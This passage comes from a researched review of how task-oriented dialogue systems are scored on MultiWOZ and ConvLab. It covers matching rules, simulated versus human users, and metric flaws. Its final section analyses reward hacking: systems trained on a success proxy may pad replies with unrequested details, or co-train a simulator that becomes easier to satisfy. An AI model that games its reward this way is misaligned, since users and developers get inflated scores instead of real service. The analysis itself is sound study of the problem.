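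Cheng and colleagues believe that the mismatch mostly lowers scores. When they replaced the recording with a simulated user, the Success rate of MTTOD, one of the best systems of the time, rose from 85.4% to 91.0%, and UBAR overtook it with 92.0%. MTTOD's Inform rate hardly changed (94.3% and 94.0%), so the gain came from supplying requested details rather than from finding better entities. The simulator builds each message from a list of the goal's unfinished parts, which may give a system more chances to supply a missing phone number than the recorded tourist did.

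A recorded user's messages are fixed, so they may not fit the system's replies, as a conversation in *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* shows. The system shows a table of two hotels with an address column. The recorded user picks the Ashley Hotel and asks for its address. The system replies that the dialogue is over and wishes the user a great day. The researchers count the conversation as complete at this point and ignore the remaining user messages. They also use the dialogue state recorded at the last included message as the goal, so the comparison leaves out any wish the user would have expressed later.

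### Bookings without availability

The original MultiWOZ database describes the hotels but does not record which rooms are free. The human clerks sometimes turned a booking down, and the annotation scheme has a label for this, but a system under test has no availability data on which to base that decision. It can announce a reference number every time or refuse about as often as the clerks did, and neither would show that it can tell whether a hotel is full.

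Fixed user messages make this worse. Suppose the clerk in the recording said that the hotel was full on Friday, and the tourist asked to try Thursday. A system that instead confirms a booking for Friday will still receive the message about Thursday next. If it then gives another reference number, the script finds the required placeholder and the conversation passes, even though the system has "booked" the tourist twice.

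Nor could any script detect the silent booking failure from the first section, because the original database keeps no record of reservations.

### Three ways to match an offer

The step that compares the offer with the goal leaves room for interpretation, since the database often returns several entities for one placeholder. Three versions were in use by 2021:

- Sampling picks one entity at random from the system's search results and checks whether it fits the goal.
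- Intersection passes the conversation if at least one of the results fits.
- Subset matching passes it only if all of them fit.

Suppose the system records that the traveller wants a cheap hotel but misses that it should be in the centre. Its search returns all ten cheap hotels, of which three are central. The conversation has a 30% chance of passing under sampling, always passes under intersection and always fails under subset matching. If 100 of 1,000 test conversations had this fault, about 30 of them would pass under sampling, all 100 under intersection and none under subset matching. The same replies could produce Inform rates that differ by ten percentage points.

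The versions also tolerate different errors. Under intersection, a system could ignore the user, search for every hotel in the city and still pass, provided that it names a hotel. Subset matching tolerates constraints that the user never gave. If the system wrongly decides that the traveller needs free parking, its shorter list will still contain only cheap central hotels, and she will never hear about the others. Sampling is closest to what a user experiences when told about one hotel from the list, but its result can change each time the script runs.

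### Thirteen systems, scored again

In 2021, Tomáš Nekvinda and Ondřej Dušek concluded that published scores were not directly comparable, because papers had prepared the data differently and left parts of the metrics unspecified. They re-evaluated 13 systems in set-ups that were as fair as they could make them. Seven were end-to-end systems, which tracked the dialogue state themselves, and six were policy optimisation models, which receive the correct state and only decide how to reply.

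Two of the end-to-end systems illustrate the size of the differences:

| System | Inform, reported | Inform, re-evaluated | Success, reported | Success, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 76.3 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| UBAR | 95.7 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 70.3 |

UBAR's published figures had relied on some ground-truth data, meaning correct labels from the dataset that a deployed system would not have. The two systems stayed in the same order, and UBAR's lead on Inform grew from 19.4 points to 25.5. But a shift of 12 to 18 points is far larger than the differences researchers usually want to detect between closely matched systems.

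DAMD's Inform rates cannot be fairly compared with the original baseline's 71.33%, because the baseline received the correct dialogue state and DAMD had to predict it. This applies to both DAMD's reported rate of 76.3% and its re-evaluated rate of 57.9%.

Nekvinda and Dušek also found that 174 of the 1,000 test goals appear in the training or validation data. Some repetition is likely in a large collection because goals come from random combinations of slots and values. The wording of the conversations would still differ, so a system cannot simply repeat a stored answer. But for about one test conversation in six, it may have learned from a conversation with the same constraints and requests, so the test is a poorer measure of how it would handle new goals.

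Only 2 of the 13 papers had people judge whole dialogues. The other 11 had no such judgments to show that a higher Success rate went with conversations that people would consider more successful. The papers used Inform and Success rates to claim progress but had hardly tested their criterion validity (see the first section).

### What a shared script repairs

Nekvinda and Dušek released a stand-alone evaluation script, with basic recommendations for using it, to make future scores comparable. If everyone prepares the data in the same way and matches offers by the same rule, differences in scores should come from the systems and not from the scoring. Without a shared script, a research group could gain several points, perhaps unknowingly, by choosing a lenient matching rule.

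The script cannot make the rates more valid. Two groups that run it on the traveller's conversation will both get a score of 1, even if the system books the wrong nights. Correcting this error would require a different rule and, to check room availability, a different database.

Scores are also hard to keep consistent when researchers retrain older systems. In their 2022 comparison, Cheng and colleagues re-implemented UBAR, which scored 91.9% on Inform and 82.8% on Success with recorded user messages. UBAR now has three published pairs of scores on nominally the same test, with Success at 70.3%, 81.8% or 82.8%. Cheng and colleagues used one script for all the systems they compared, so the ranking within their paper is sound, though their scores are hard to compare with those in other papers.

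### The rates in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Inform and Success for systems based on large language models. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) reports both on the first edition, MultiWOZ 2.0, after training on 5%, 10% and 20% of the data. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) reports them on MultiWOZ 2.0 and on 2.2, a later edition with corrected annotations. It takes the 2.2 scores for three competing systems from another paper. Given the 2021 re-evaluation, this is safe only if both papers used the same script and prepared the data in the same way.

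The highest scores are now close to the maximum. *DarwinTOD* (2026) presents a system designed to keep improving as it handles conversations. With GPT-5.1 as its language model, the system scores 99.10% on Inform and 96.20% on Success on MultiWOZ 2.0. On MultiWOZ 2.2 it scores 96.48% and 90.12%, so the choice of edition alone changes Success by about six points. That is more than the 3.3-point gap between GPT-5.1 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B on MultiWOZ 2.0.

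*DarwinTOD* also ranks systems by a combined score, which is common in MultiWOZ papers:

Combine = 0.5 × (Inform + Success) + BLEU

BLEU measures how many short word sequences a system's reply shares with a reference text, in this case the recorded clerk's reply. Under this formula, one extra point of BLEU offsets a drop of two percentage points in Success. As Inform and Success approach 100%, BLEU accounts for more of the difference between systems. On MultiWOZ 2.1, the GPT-5.1 version beats the Qwen3-8B version by 2.91 points on the combined score, and 1.86 of those points come from BLEU. The GPT-5.1 version's Inform rate is slightly lower, at 99.40% compared with 99.62%.

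BLEU measures how closely a reply resembles the one a clerk wrote, which does not in itself help the traveller. It is also unreliable for judging individual replies, because there are many good ways to answer. Cheng and colleagues examined the 7,372 replies that MTTOD produced for the test set and found that the average BLEU score was 19.47, but 4,686 of the replies scored below 1.

Other recent papers define success differently. *SpeakRL* (2025) and *MAC* (2025), both about systems that ask users for clarification, count a conversation on MultiWOZ 2.4 as successful if all the constraints in the goal are met by the end. Read literally, this leaves out requests, so a system that never gave a requested phone number could pass. Both papers use a language model as a judge, and because its verdicts vary, they repeat each experiment five times and report the average. *MAC* also reports the best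 of the five runs, which is a poor estimate of what a user could expect because it can never be lower than the average and rises with the amount of random variation.

*TRACER* (2026), which aims to predict during a conversation whether it will fail, uses another definition on the same edition. For hotels, restaurants and trains, a conversation is successful only if the system confirmed at least one booking. For attractions, taxis, hospitals and the police, the final dialogue state has to satisfy the goal. This rule gives bookings more weight than the original Success rate does. As written, it would count a conversation as a failure if the tourist only wanted a restaurant's phone number. A tourist who wanted both a hotel and a restaurant table could get only one of them booked, and the conversation would still count as a success.

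*Lost with a Map* (2026) runs MultiWOZ as a live conversation with a simulated user instead of using the recordings, an approach described in the next section. For each search the system makes, the paper also reports whether the results contain exactly the same entity names as a reference search. This check is stricter than any of the three matching rules above. It would catch both the system that left out the centre requirement and the one that added a parking requirement, as long as the error changed the list of hotels.

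*Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* reports Inform and Success rates of 100% on the single-domain test conversations of MultiWOZ 2.2. The researchers had to deal with errors in the dataset. In one conversation, the user first asks for a train from Cambridge to Bishops Stortford and later reverses the direction, but the labelled goal keeps the original one. A system that follows the user would fail against this label, and the researchers argue for comparing its answer with the correct goal instead.

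In another conversation, the user asked for a four-star hotel in the east with free wifi and free parking. Only guesthouses in the database fit, and the clerk in the recording offered one. "Hotel" is ambiguous in MultiWOZ because it names both the whole domain and one of the two types of accommodation in it. The researchers' system took it to mean the type and found nothing. After the researchers changed its instructions to ignore the type of accommodation, it offered the user a table of guesthouses.

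## ConvLab: match and booking rates with simulated users

MultiWOZ dialogues are recorded, so the tourist in them cannot answer a question that the original clerk never asked. ConvLab, an open-source toolkit for building and testing task-oriented systems, avoids this by having a complete system converse with a user simulator. *ConvLab-2*, a guide to the toolkit's second version by Tsinghua University's conversational AI group (thu-coai), describes a test of 1,000 simulated conversations on MultiWOZ. It reports completion, success, booking rate, and the precision, recall and F1 of the information given. Other papers use several of these names for different calculations.

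### A goal, a stack and hand-written rules

The test in the guide uses an agenda-based simulator, the type described in the first section. Takanobu, Liang and Huang (2020) explain in *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* that only the user's side knows the goal, only the system can search the database, and conversation is the only way either can learn what the other knows.

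The simulator plans each message as a set of dialogue acts, which are structured summaries of what a message does. "I'd like a cheap hotel" becomes (inform, hotel, price range, cheap), and "What's the phone number?" becomes (request, hotel, phone number). A language-understanding module converts each system reply into acts, a policy picks the acts for the user's next message, and a generation module puts them into words. The policy consists of the stack and the rules for changing it.

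In the hotel example, the policy takes the price range and area off the top of the stack, and the simulator asks for a cheap hotel in the centre. The system replies that the Rose Hotel fits and asks how many nights the user will stay. When the system asks a direct question, a rule can move the answer to the top of the stack, so the simulator gives the number of nights before it asks for the phone number. If the system had found no hotel, another rule could have replaced one of the constraints. The simulator says goodbye when it has nothing left to say or ask. In thu-coai's *tatk.policy.rule.multiwoz package*, which documents a simulator of this kind, the function that tests whether the task is complete checks that all requests have been met.

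The agenda stack keeps the simulated user consistent. *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Terragni, Filipavicius and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with one of the earliest simulators, which chose each user act from the system's last act alone, regardless of whether the user's goal stayed coherent. However, developers have to write an agenda's rules by hand and cannot transfer them to a new domain.

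### What each score counts

Match rate is the degree to which the booked entities satisfy the constraints in the goal. Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, score each domain from 0 to 1, give 0 where the system failed to book anything, and average the domains. The programmer truthless, in *metrics.py*, spells out the arithmetic in public code. The script looks up the booked entity in the database and calculates:

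match = constraints the entity satisfies / constraints in the goal

A cheap hotel in the north satisfies one of the traveller's two constraints, so it scores 0.5. If her goal also included a restaurant table and the system didn't book one, the conversation would average 0.25. Some bookings match very easily. Any taxi scores 1, and a train at 9 p.m. satisfies a request to leave after 1 p.m.

Terragni and colleagues define booking rate as the share of booking slots filled with the values in the goal. If the goal is two nights from Friday and the system books two nights from Thursday, one of the two slots is right and the rate is 0.5. The ConvLab-2 guide, however, describes its "Book" score as how many of the booked entities satisfy the user's constraints, which is close to the match rate. A paper's "book rate" may therefore measure whether the system booked the right dates or whether it chose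 a suitable hotel.

The inform scores compare the slots that the system supplied with the slots that the user requested:

precision = requested slots supplied / all slots supplied

recall = requested slots supplied / slots requested

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When it calculates precision, the script by truthless ignores any slot that appears in the goal as a constraint, so a system can repeat that the hotel is cheap and central without a penalty. If the system gives the traveller only the phone number, precision, recall and F1 are all 1. If it adds four other details that users can request, such as the address and postcode, recall is still 1, but precision falls to 1/5 (0.2) and F1 to 0.33.

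In their 2019 paper, Takanobu and colleagues chose F1 to penalize policies that recite every attribute of an entity, which get high recall but low precision. But they count a conversation as successful if inform recall and match rate are both 1, whatever the precision. The table applies these definitions to the hotel goal. It takes completion and booking rate from Terragni and colleagues, and omits the booking reference number to keep the arithmetic simple.

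| What the system does | Match | Booking rate | Completion | Inform precision | Inform recall | Inform F1 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books a fitting hotel for the right nights and gives the phone number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does the same, but books three nights from Thursday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Books a cheap hotel in the north for the right nights and gives its phone number | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
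| Books a fitting hotel for the right nights and gives the phone number and four other details | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Books a fitting hotel for the right nights but gives no phone number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that recites everything counts as just as successful as one that answers only the question. Whether this matters depends on the service. A traveller can glance past four extra details on a screen, but over the telephone she would have to listen to them all.

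A booking for the wrong nights also passes, as it did under the MultiWOZ script, because match rate compares only the hotel's attributes with the goal. Terragni and colleagues describe a stricter success rule that also requires the values of the booked slots to match, so the second conversation would fail under it. The script by truthless also gives full credit for a wrong phone number, because it checks only that the system supplied a slot called "phone", while Terragni and colleagues count a slot with an invalid value as an error.

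### Completed bookings with wrong values

The completion column is 1 in every row because Terragni and colleagues set it to 1 whenever the conversation filled all the booking slots in the goal, "disregarding if the value is correct". For example, a booking for three nights from Thursday fills the slots for the day and the length of stay, and so does a booking for two nights from Friday.

The completion rate is useful for showing whether conversations reach the point of booking. A developer who sees high completion and low success knows to look for wrong values or missing answers rather than conversations that broke off. With one of Terragni and colleagues' simulators, completion was 86% and success 60%. But someone who takes "completion rate" in its everyday sense would think that 86% of users got what they came for.

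"Complete" has another meaning in the ConvLab-2 guide, where the simulator's own agenda policy determines whether the goal is complete, without an external evaluator. The toolkit's default pipeline scored 90.5% on completion and 81.3% on success, so in at least 9% of conversations the simulator recorded a finished task that failed the check on requests and constraints. Like the yes-or-no question that Walker put to callers of the email system, this measure comes from the user's side of the conversation and can be wrong in the same way.

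The columns in such tables do not always cover the same conversations, either. One system in the guide has a success rate of 35.9% and a booking rate of 17.6%. If success requires every booked entity to fit, the success rate could not exceed the booking rate over the same conversations. The likely explanation is that conversations whose goals involve no booking can succeed but are left out of the booking rate.

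### Sixteen systems, a thousand goals

*Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* used the first version of ConvLab to compare 16 configurations of the systems available in early 2020. Four were pipelines of separate components, ten used joint models that merged some of the components, and two were end-to-end systems. Large language models have since replaced most of these designs, but the study is still useful for evaluating the metrics because it scored the same systems in several ways.

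The researchers tested every system on the same 1,000 goals, of which 328 covered one domain, 549 covered two and 123 covered three. If nothing in the database matched a sampled goal, they drew new constraints until something did. A simulated user could start with a request that nothing in the database matched and change it when the system said that nothing was available, so success was always possible. A conversation failed if the system did not meet the goal within 20 turns, each made up of one message from the user and one from the system.

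The best pipeline used BERT, a pretrained language model, to interpret the user's messages. Hand-written rules tracked the dialogue state and chose the next action, and the system replied with sentences retrieved from the dataset. This pipeline succeeded in 80.9% of conversations, with a match rate of 90.54% and an average of 6.79 turns. DAMD, the better of the two end-to-end systems, succeeded in 48.5%. The researchers attribute the pipeline's lead to its more detailed training labels, which marked the purpose of each message as well as the values it contained.

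Both figures depend on the mix of goals. In a separate run with 100 goals for each number of domains, the pipeline's success fell from 87% with one domain to 69% with three, while DAMD's fell from 65% to 12%. The gap between the two systems would therefore be about 22 points in a test with only single-domain goals and 57 points in one with only three-domain goals.

The scores of individual components did not always predict which complete system would do better. TRADE and SUMBT are dialogue state trackers, which researchers usually compare by joint accuracy, the share of turns in recorded conversations at which every value in the state is correct. TRADE had the higher joint accuracy, 48.62% against 46.65%. But in systems with the same rules and the same retrieved sentences, the one with TRADE succeeded in 22.4% of conversations and the one with SUMBT in 27.8%. Each system was tested on 1,000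 conversations, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The ConvLab-2 guide reports a larger reversal, with TRADE ahead by 40% to 30% on joint accuracy but behind by 20.1% to 29.4% on success.

The researchers suspect errors in the dataset's state labels, which would make joint accuracy a poor guide. Joint accuracy also weights every turn equally, although some errors harm a conversation much more than others. In one sample dialogue, the system using SUMBT missed the price range the simulated user had asked for and never recovered. The simulated user kept asking for the hotel's postcode, and the system replied by thanking it for using the service.

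Fluent wording predicted task success even less well. When the researchers replaced the retrieved sentences in the best pipeline with the output of SCLSTM, a neural text generator, the BLEU score rose from 33.1 to 51.6, but success fell from 80.9% to 43.0%. The researchers suggest that missing or superfluous slot values in a reply do more harm than clumsy phrasing.

### The same systems with people

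To test how well the simulated results held with people, the researchers chose five of the 16 systems and hired 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to talk to each one. Each worker then judged whether the task had succeeded and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the system understood them and how appropriate its replies were. Two of the five systems use LaRL, a model that chooses the next action and writes the reply in a single step.

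| System | Success with the simulator | Success judged by people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rules and retrieved sentences | 80.9% | 62% | 0.57 |
| DAMD | 48.5% | 23% | 0.55 |
| BERT, rule-based tracking and LaRL | 47.7% | 23% | 0.53 |
| SUMBT and LaRL | 40.4% | 14% | 0.46 |
| SUMBT, rules and retrieved sentences | 27.8% | 27% | 0.72 |

The researchers conclude that simulation correlates moderately well with human evaluation and is a valid alternative to it, especially early in development. They also say that simulation "remarkably overestimates" how well systems perform with people.

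The figures support part of the conclusion. The best system led by 32 points in simulation, and people preferred the same system by 35. They also gave it the highest ratings, 3.62 for understanding and 3.69 for its replies, while no other system reached 3. A developer choosing among these five systems by simulation alone would have chosen the one people preferred.

Below first place, the rankings from simulation and from people differ. The SUMBT system with rules came last in simulation and second with people. Its lead over DAMD with people, 27% against 23%, is well within chance for groups of 100. SUMBT with LaRL scored 12.6 points above the rules version in simulation but 13 points below it with people. If each worker held one conversation per system and the conversations were independent, a 13-point or larger gap between two equally good systems would occur by chance about 2% of the time.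 There are ten pairs of systems to compare, so one such result is suggestive, not conclusive. Still, a team that used the simulator to decide whether to adopt LaRL alongside SUMBT would probably have made its system worse for people.

The success rates in the table have a correlation of 0.84 across the five systems, but this depends almost entirely on the best pipeline. Without it, the correlation is about −0.3. Four systems are too few to show that the relationship is negative, but there is no evidence here that the simulator can rank systems of middling quality.

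The last column gives one correlation for each system, which presumably describes whether the goals on which the system succeeded in simulation were also the goals on which it succeeded with people. A correlation of 0.57 means that the simulated results partly predict which goals are hard for that system. It doesn't show which of two systems is better, and it would stay the same if every success rate fell by half. DAMD's correlation is close to the best pipeline's, although DAMD lost more than half of its success rate and the pipeline lost less than a quarter.

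The comparison also changes both the type of user and the definition of success. In simulation, a conversation succeeded if its inform recall and match rate were both 1, whereas with people it succeeded if the worker thought it had. Some of the drop from 80.9% to 62% may come from people phrasing their wishes in ways the system could not handle, which is the researchers' explanation. Some may also come from workers who misread their goal or marked a conversation as a failure because it was tiresome. Separating these causes would require applying the automatic rule to the human conversations as well, and the study reports no such scores.

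One sample dialogue illustrates the difference in behaviour. A person who had asked for train tickets for seven people checked the booking by asking whether there were seven seats. The system replied with the reference number, as it had when the person asked about the party of seven just before. The person thanked it and said goodbye, and the study counts the conversation as a success. A simulator without that question in its stack would not have exposed the system's inability to answer it.

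People also took longer, averaging 18.58 turns with the best pipeline, compared with 6.79 for the simulator. The human average for one system, 20.63, is above the 20-turn limit, so either the limit did not apply to people or the study counted their turns differently. Under a strict limit of 20 exchanges, some conversations that workers considered successful might have failed.

Simulation is a reasonable way for a team with an unfinished system to find conversations that fail and to reject designs that are much worse than the alternatives. It is a poor basis for claiming that one system beats another by ten points, or for predicting what share of a hotel's guests will manage to book. Microsoft's *DSTC9 Proposal* (2020), which planned a research competition using ConvLab-2, included both an automatic script with a simulator and human evaluation through Mechanical Turk.

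### When the simulator misunderstands

In the 2020 study, the scoring program calculated inform F1 and match rate from the dialogue acts that entered and left the simulator's policy, rather than by comparing the system's sentences directly with the goal. An error in the simulator's language-understanding module therefore affects both the user's next message and the score.

For the hotel goal, the system might reply, "You can ring the Rose Hotel on 555 0134." If the module fails to recognise this as a phone number, the request stays on the stack. The simulator repeats the request, the system gives the same correct answer, and the module fails again. After 20 turns, the conversation counts as a failure with an inform recall of 0, although a human reader would have had the number after the first reply. Such errors are not rare in these modules. MILU, the model that processed the system's replies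 in the 2020 study, had an overall F1 of about 83% when the researchers tested it on understanding users.

A misunderstanding can also raise a score. In another of the study's sample dialogues, the goal includes a request for a hotel's postcode and address. The system gives the postcode, but the simulated user never asks for the address, and none appears in the transcript. The study labels the conversation a success without explaining why. The simulator's module may have misidentified part of an earlier reply as an address. The policy would then have crossed the request off, and the scoring program would have counted it as answered.

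Errors can also start in the simulator's messages. Terragni and colleagues ran one unchanged system, a pipeline much like the best one in the 2020 study, with several simulators for 200 conversations each. The system succeeded in 83% of conversations with an agenda-based simulator that wrote its messages from templates. When they replaced the templates with a neural text generator and kept the same agenda, success fell to 60%. Both runs used the same kind of goals and rules for pursuing them, so the wording of the user's messages was enough to lower the success rate by 23 percentage points.

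Terragni and colleagues also tried large language models as simulated users. With GPT-3.5 in that role, the same system succeeded in only 29% or 30% of conversations, depending on how they chose the examples in the model's instructions. Some failures came from the system, which could not interpret "May I have their telephone number, please?" When it found no dialogue act in a message, it said goodbye, which sometimes led the language model to end the conversation early. Other failures came from the simulated user, which in one case did not ask for a price range that its goal required and in another turned down Chinese food for no reason. The researchers therefore interpret the success rate as a measure of how well the two programs communicate.

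The 83% may not be the system's true score, even though the agenda-based simulator makes fewer mistakes of its own. Terragni and colleagues attribute the result to how closely this template-based simulator fits the system. Its messages contained only 527 different words, compared with an average of 919 in equally large samples of human conversations. The small vocabulary makes the simulator easy for the system to understand, possibly easier than a real traveller would be. The section on τ-bench compares language-model simulators with real customers.

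When people replaced the simulator, the two systems that used retrieved sentences kept more of their success rate than the three that composed their own. This suggests that the simulator did not favour pipelines over systems that write their own replies, even though it and the pipelines both rely on templates and retrieved sentences. If it had underrated the systems that write their own replies, they should have kept more of their success rate with people.

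Results can also differ between versions of the toolkit. The ConvLab-2 guide reports a success rate of 34.3% for DAMD, down from 48.5% in the 2020 study, while the default pipeline scores 81.3%, almost the same as before. The simulator in the guide used BERT instead of MILU to interpret replies, and templates instead of retrieved sentences. Other changes to the software or the data may also have contributed. According to the guide, its results apply only to older versions of the code, and the developers planned to update them after improving the simulator's policy.

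Developers can let the system and the simulator exchange dialogue acts directly, as Takanobu and colleagues did in 2019, so that a correct system never loses points because the simulator misread a phone number. This is a sensible way to test a policy in isolation, but it cannot test an end-to-end system that produces only text, and it cannot reveal whether a system misunderstands its users. When the two sides converse in sentences, someone has to read a sample of the failed and successful transcripts to learn whether the score reflects the system's mistakes or the simulator's. This matters even more when the simulator's score is used as a reward, because training can then reinforce whatever phrasing the simulator happens to accept.

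## What happens when systems are trained to raise the success score

Flaws in a success metric matter more when it is used to train a system than when it is used to compare finished systems. A metric that ignores booking dates may do little harm in a comparison of systems that all learned by copying human clerks. But a system trained to score well on that metric is not rewarded for getting the dates right.

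### Turning the score into a reward

Most systems first learn by imitation, in a supervised stage that makes the recorded clerk's replies more probable. *DORA* (Jeon and Lee, 2021) gives two reasons for adding reinforcement learning. The labels contain errors, and a user's message usually has many good answers, but the recording contains only one. Reinforcement learning lets the system try other answers and reinforces those that lead to success. It rarely replaces imitation, because training from scratch this way is almost impossible. Jeon and Lee report that their system, DORA, raised the success rate by 6.6 points on MultiWOZ 2.0 and 10.9 points on 2.1.

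Cheng and colleagues used the simplest possible reward, R. If a simulated conversation met the user's goal, R was 1 for every turn in it, and otherwise 0. Training then adjusts the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in proportion to

γ^(n − i) × R

where n is the number of tokens in the reply, i is the token's position and γ is a discount factor. If γ were 0.99, the last token of a 20-token reply would get full credit and the first would get 0.83. Under this formula a failed conversation changes nothing, while a successful one makes every token in it more likely, including those that contributed nothing. If the traveller's conversation passes and one reply happened to contain a phone number she had not asked for, unrequested phone numbers become more likely.

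Other rewards also penalize long conversations. LUSTER, the system in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, loses 1 point for each turn before the last, then gains 80 points for success or loses 40 for failure. A ten-turn conversation earns 71 points if it succeeds and −49 if it fails. Like PARADISE, this reward combines success and a penalty in one score, but its designers chose the weights themselves, while PARADISE estimates them from users' ratings.

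### A formal account of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define precisely how training on a score can go wrong. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, which in a dialogue means choosing what to say. The true reward is what the designers care about, and the proxy reward is what they train on. J is the average total reward that a policy earns. The two rewards are hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies A and B for which

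J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) and J_true(B) < J_true(A)

Suppose the proxy is MultiWOZ Success, which ignores booking dates, and the true reward is 1 only if the conversation passes that test and the booking is also for the right nights. Policy A reads the dates back before it books, and sometimes the conversation ends before it has given every requested detail. Policy B books at once and adds the phone and reference numbers to every reply. With 100 travellers each, they might do as follows:

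| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that pass the Success test | 80 | 90 |
| Of those, bookings for the right nights | 75 | 60 |
| Proxy reward | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| True reward | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Switching from A to B raises the proxy reward by 0.10 and lowers the true reward by 0.15. The same happens in a gradual switch. If a system follows B in a fraction p of its conversations and A in the rest, its proxy reward is 0.80 + 0.10p and its true reward is 0.75 − 0.15p. Developers who track only the proxy would therefore see every small step towards B as progress and have no reason to stop.

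Skalse and colleagues proved that this possibility is hard to exclude. If the system can adopt any policy, including any mixture of policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one gives every policy the same value. A success rule that leaves out something travellers need is therefore hackable in principle. If the system can choose only from a finite set of policies, a simpler proxy can be safe, which is one reason to keep a system close to what it learned by imitation.

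The theorem does not imply that training will find policy B, or that a system with a high score has hacked its reward. It also implies nothing about intent, because the definition compares only average rewards. Researchers have to examine what trained systems do to learn whether hacking has happened.

### Higher scores from fewer phrases

In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) scored the human clerks' recorded replies with the same script they used to re-evaluate the systems. The clerks scored 93.7% on Inform and 90.9% on Success, computed as described in the section on MultiWOZ. LAVA, which uses reinforcement learning, scored higher on both. The table compares the clerks with the six systems that received the correct dialogue state.

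| Replies from | Reinforcement learning | Inform | Success | Different words | Different three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerks | – | 93.7 | 90.9 | 1,407 | 25,212 |
| LAVA | yes | 95.9 | 93.5 | 176 | 708 |
| HDNO | yes | 93.3 | 83.4 | 103 | 315 |
| SFN | yes | 93.4 | 82.3 | 188 | 1,218 |
| MarCo | no | 94.5 | 87.2 | 319 | 3,002 |
| HDSA | no | 87.9 | 79.4 | 259 | 2,019 |
| UniConv | no | 66.7 | 58.7 | 338 | 2,932 |

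Nekvinda and Dušek replaced names, phone numbers and other values with placeholders before counting words, so the clerks' total mostly reflects their phrasing. HDNO's replies to the whole test set contain roughly 110,000 tokens (words, placeholders and punctuation marks) but only 315 different three-token sequences.

LAVA, HDNO and SFN, the three systems that use reinforcement learning, have the lowest counts of the 13 systems in the study. If reinforcement learning had no effect on variety, all three would come last by chance about once in 286 times. However, they also differ from the others in design, and Nekvinda and Dušek did not compare any of them with a version trained by imitation alone. The systems without reinforcement learning also have far lower counts than the clerks. The most varied of them, SOLOIST, used 7,923 sequences, and DAMD used 1,755, not many more than SFN.

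At least part of LAVA's 2.6-point lead over the clerks came from avoiding whatever the script's matching rule wrongly penalises. The test set contains only conversations in which a clerk finished the task, so when the script marks 9% of them as failures, the cause is probably more often the labels and the matching rule than the clerks. Under a more lenient version of the script, the clerks' Success rises to 96.6% and LAVA's to 95.9%, which puts LAVA 0.7 points behind.

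### Gaming, uniformity or better service

The small vocabulary could be harmless. A success reward doesn't favour variety, so if ten ways of offering a hotel all pass, training can settle on one of them and the traveller still gets a hotel. The comparison with the clerks also exaggerates the difference, because the clerks' replies come from a large pool of online workers, and any one worker would have repeated herself more. Nekvinda and Dušek suggest that variety indicates how natural a system feels over longer use. Someone who books one hotel a year may therefore never notice the repetition.

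LAVA may also do the task better than the other systems. It may use stock sentences to name a suitable hotel at the right moment and answer questions that the others overlook. If so, its high Success rate is accurate and its low count of phrases is irrelevant.

Alternatively, the system may be gaming the score, for example by giving phone numbers and postcodes whether or not the user wants them. LAVA is unlikely to be reciting every detail, because that would make its replies long, and they average 13.3 words compared with 14.1 for the clerks' replies, but a short reply can still contain an unnecessary phone number.

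Using a small range of phrases does not seem to raise the Success rate by itself. HDNO uses the fewest different sequences, but its Success rate is lower than that of MarCo, which used nearly ten times as many and no reinforcement learning. BLEU, which measures overlap with the clerk's wording, would not reveal the small range either, since HDNO scores 17.8 against one standard set of references and UBAR, with 5,238 different sequences, scores 17.6.

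The counts fit all of these explanations, but other evidence could help distinguish them. Nekvinda and Dušek released the outputs of every system they compared, so anyone could check how often LAVA and the clerks give details the user did not request. It would be good evidence of gaming if LAVA did this much more often than a version of itself trained only by imitation. Researchers could also delete the request for a phone number from a recorded conversation and run the system on the edited version. A system that gives the number in response to the request should then leave it out.

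To find out whether LAVA serves travellers better, researchers would have to let people use it with real names and numbers instead of placeholders, then compare the resulting bookings with what those people wanted. LAVA also selects among latent actions, which Jeon and Lee point out are internal codes that people cannot interpret. DORA instead generates explicit actions, such as "give the phone number", which a developer can count or filter before the system puts them into words.

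### Training a system and its simulated user together

Cheng and colleagues compared scores before and after training, which the LAVA figures don't do. They started with MTTOD, which had learned by imitation, and a simulated user based on a language model. In each round of reinforcement learning, they drew 200 goals and ran 400 conversations, updating only one of the two programs during the first 200 and only the other during the next 200. Over five runs, Inform rose from 94.0% to an average of 98.0%, and Success from 91.0% to 97.1%.

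Both programs received the reward, and Cheng and colleagues measured the final scores with the retrained simulator. The system may have become better at helping users, or the simulator may have become easier to help, for instance by phrasing its requests in ways the system reliably understands. Real users, such as hotel guests, will not adapt their phrasing over hundreds of practice conversations. Testing the retrained system with the original simulator, or with people, would separate these effects, but the paper reports neither test.

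Cheng and colleagues did notice a change in the replies. In one conversation, the simulated user asks for a restaurant's postcode and phone number, and the retrained system begins its answer with the restaurant's name and postcode, "Cote is cb21uf". They attribute such phrases to the reward, since names and postcodes count towards Inform and Success but grammar does not. The reply is less clear, but it does contain the postcode the user asked for, so it isn't a false claim of success.

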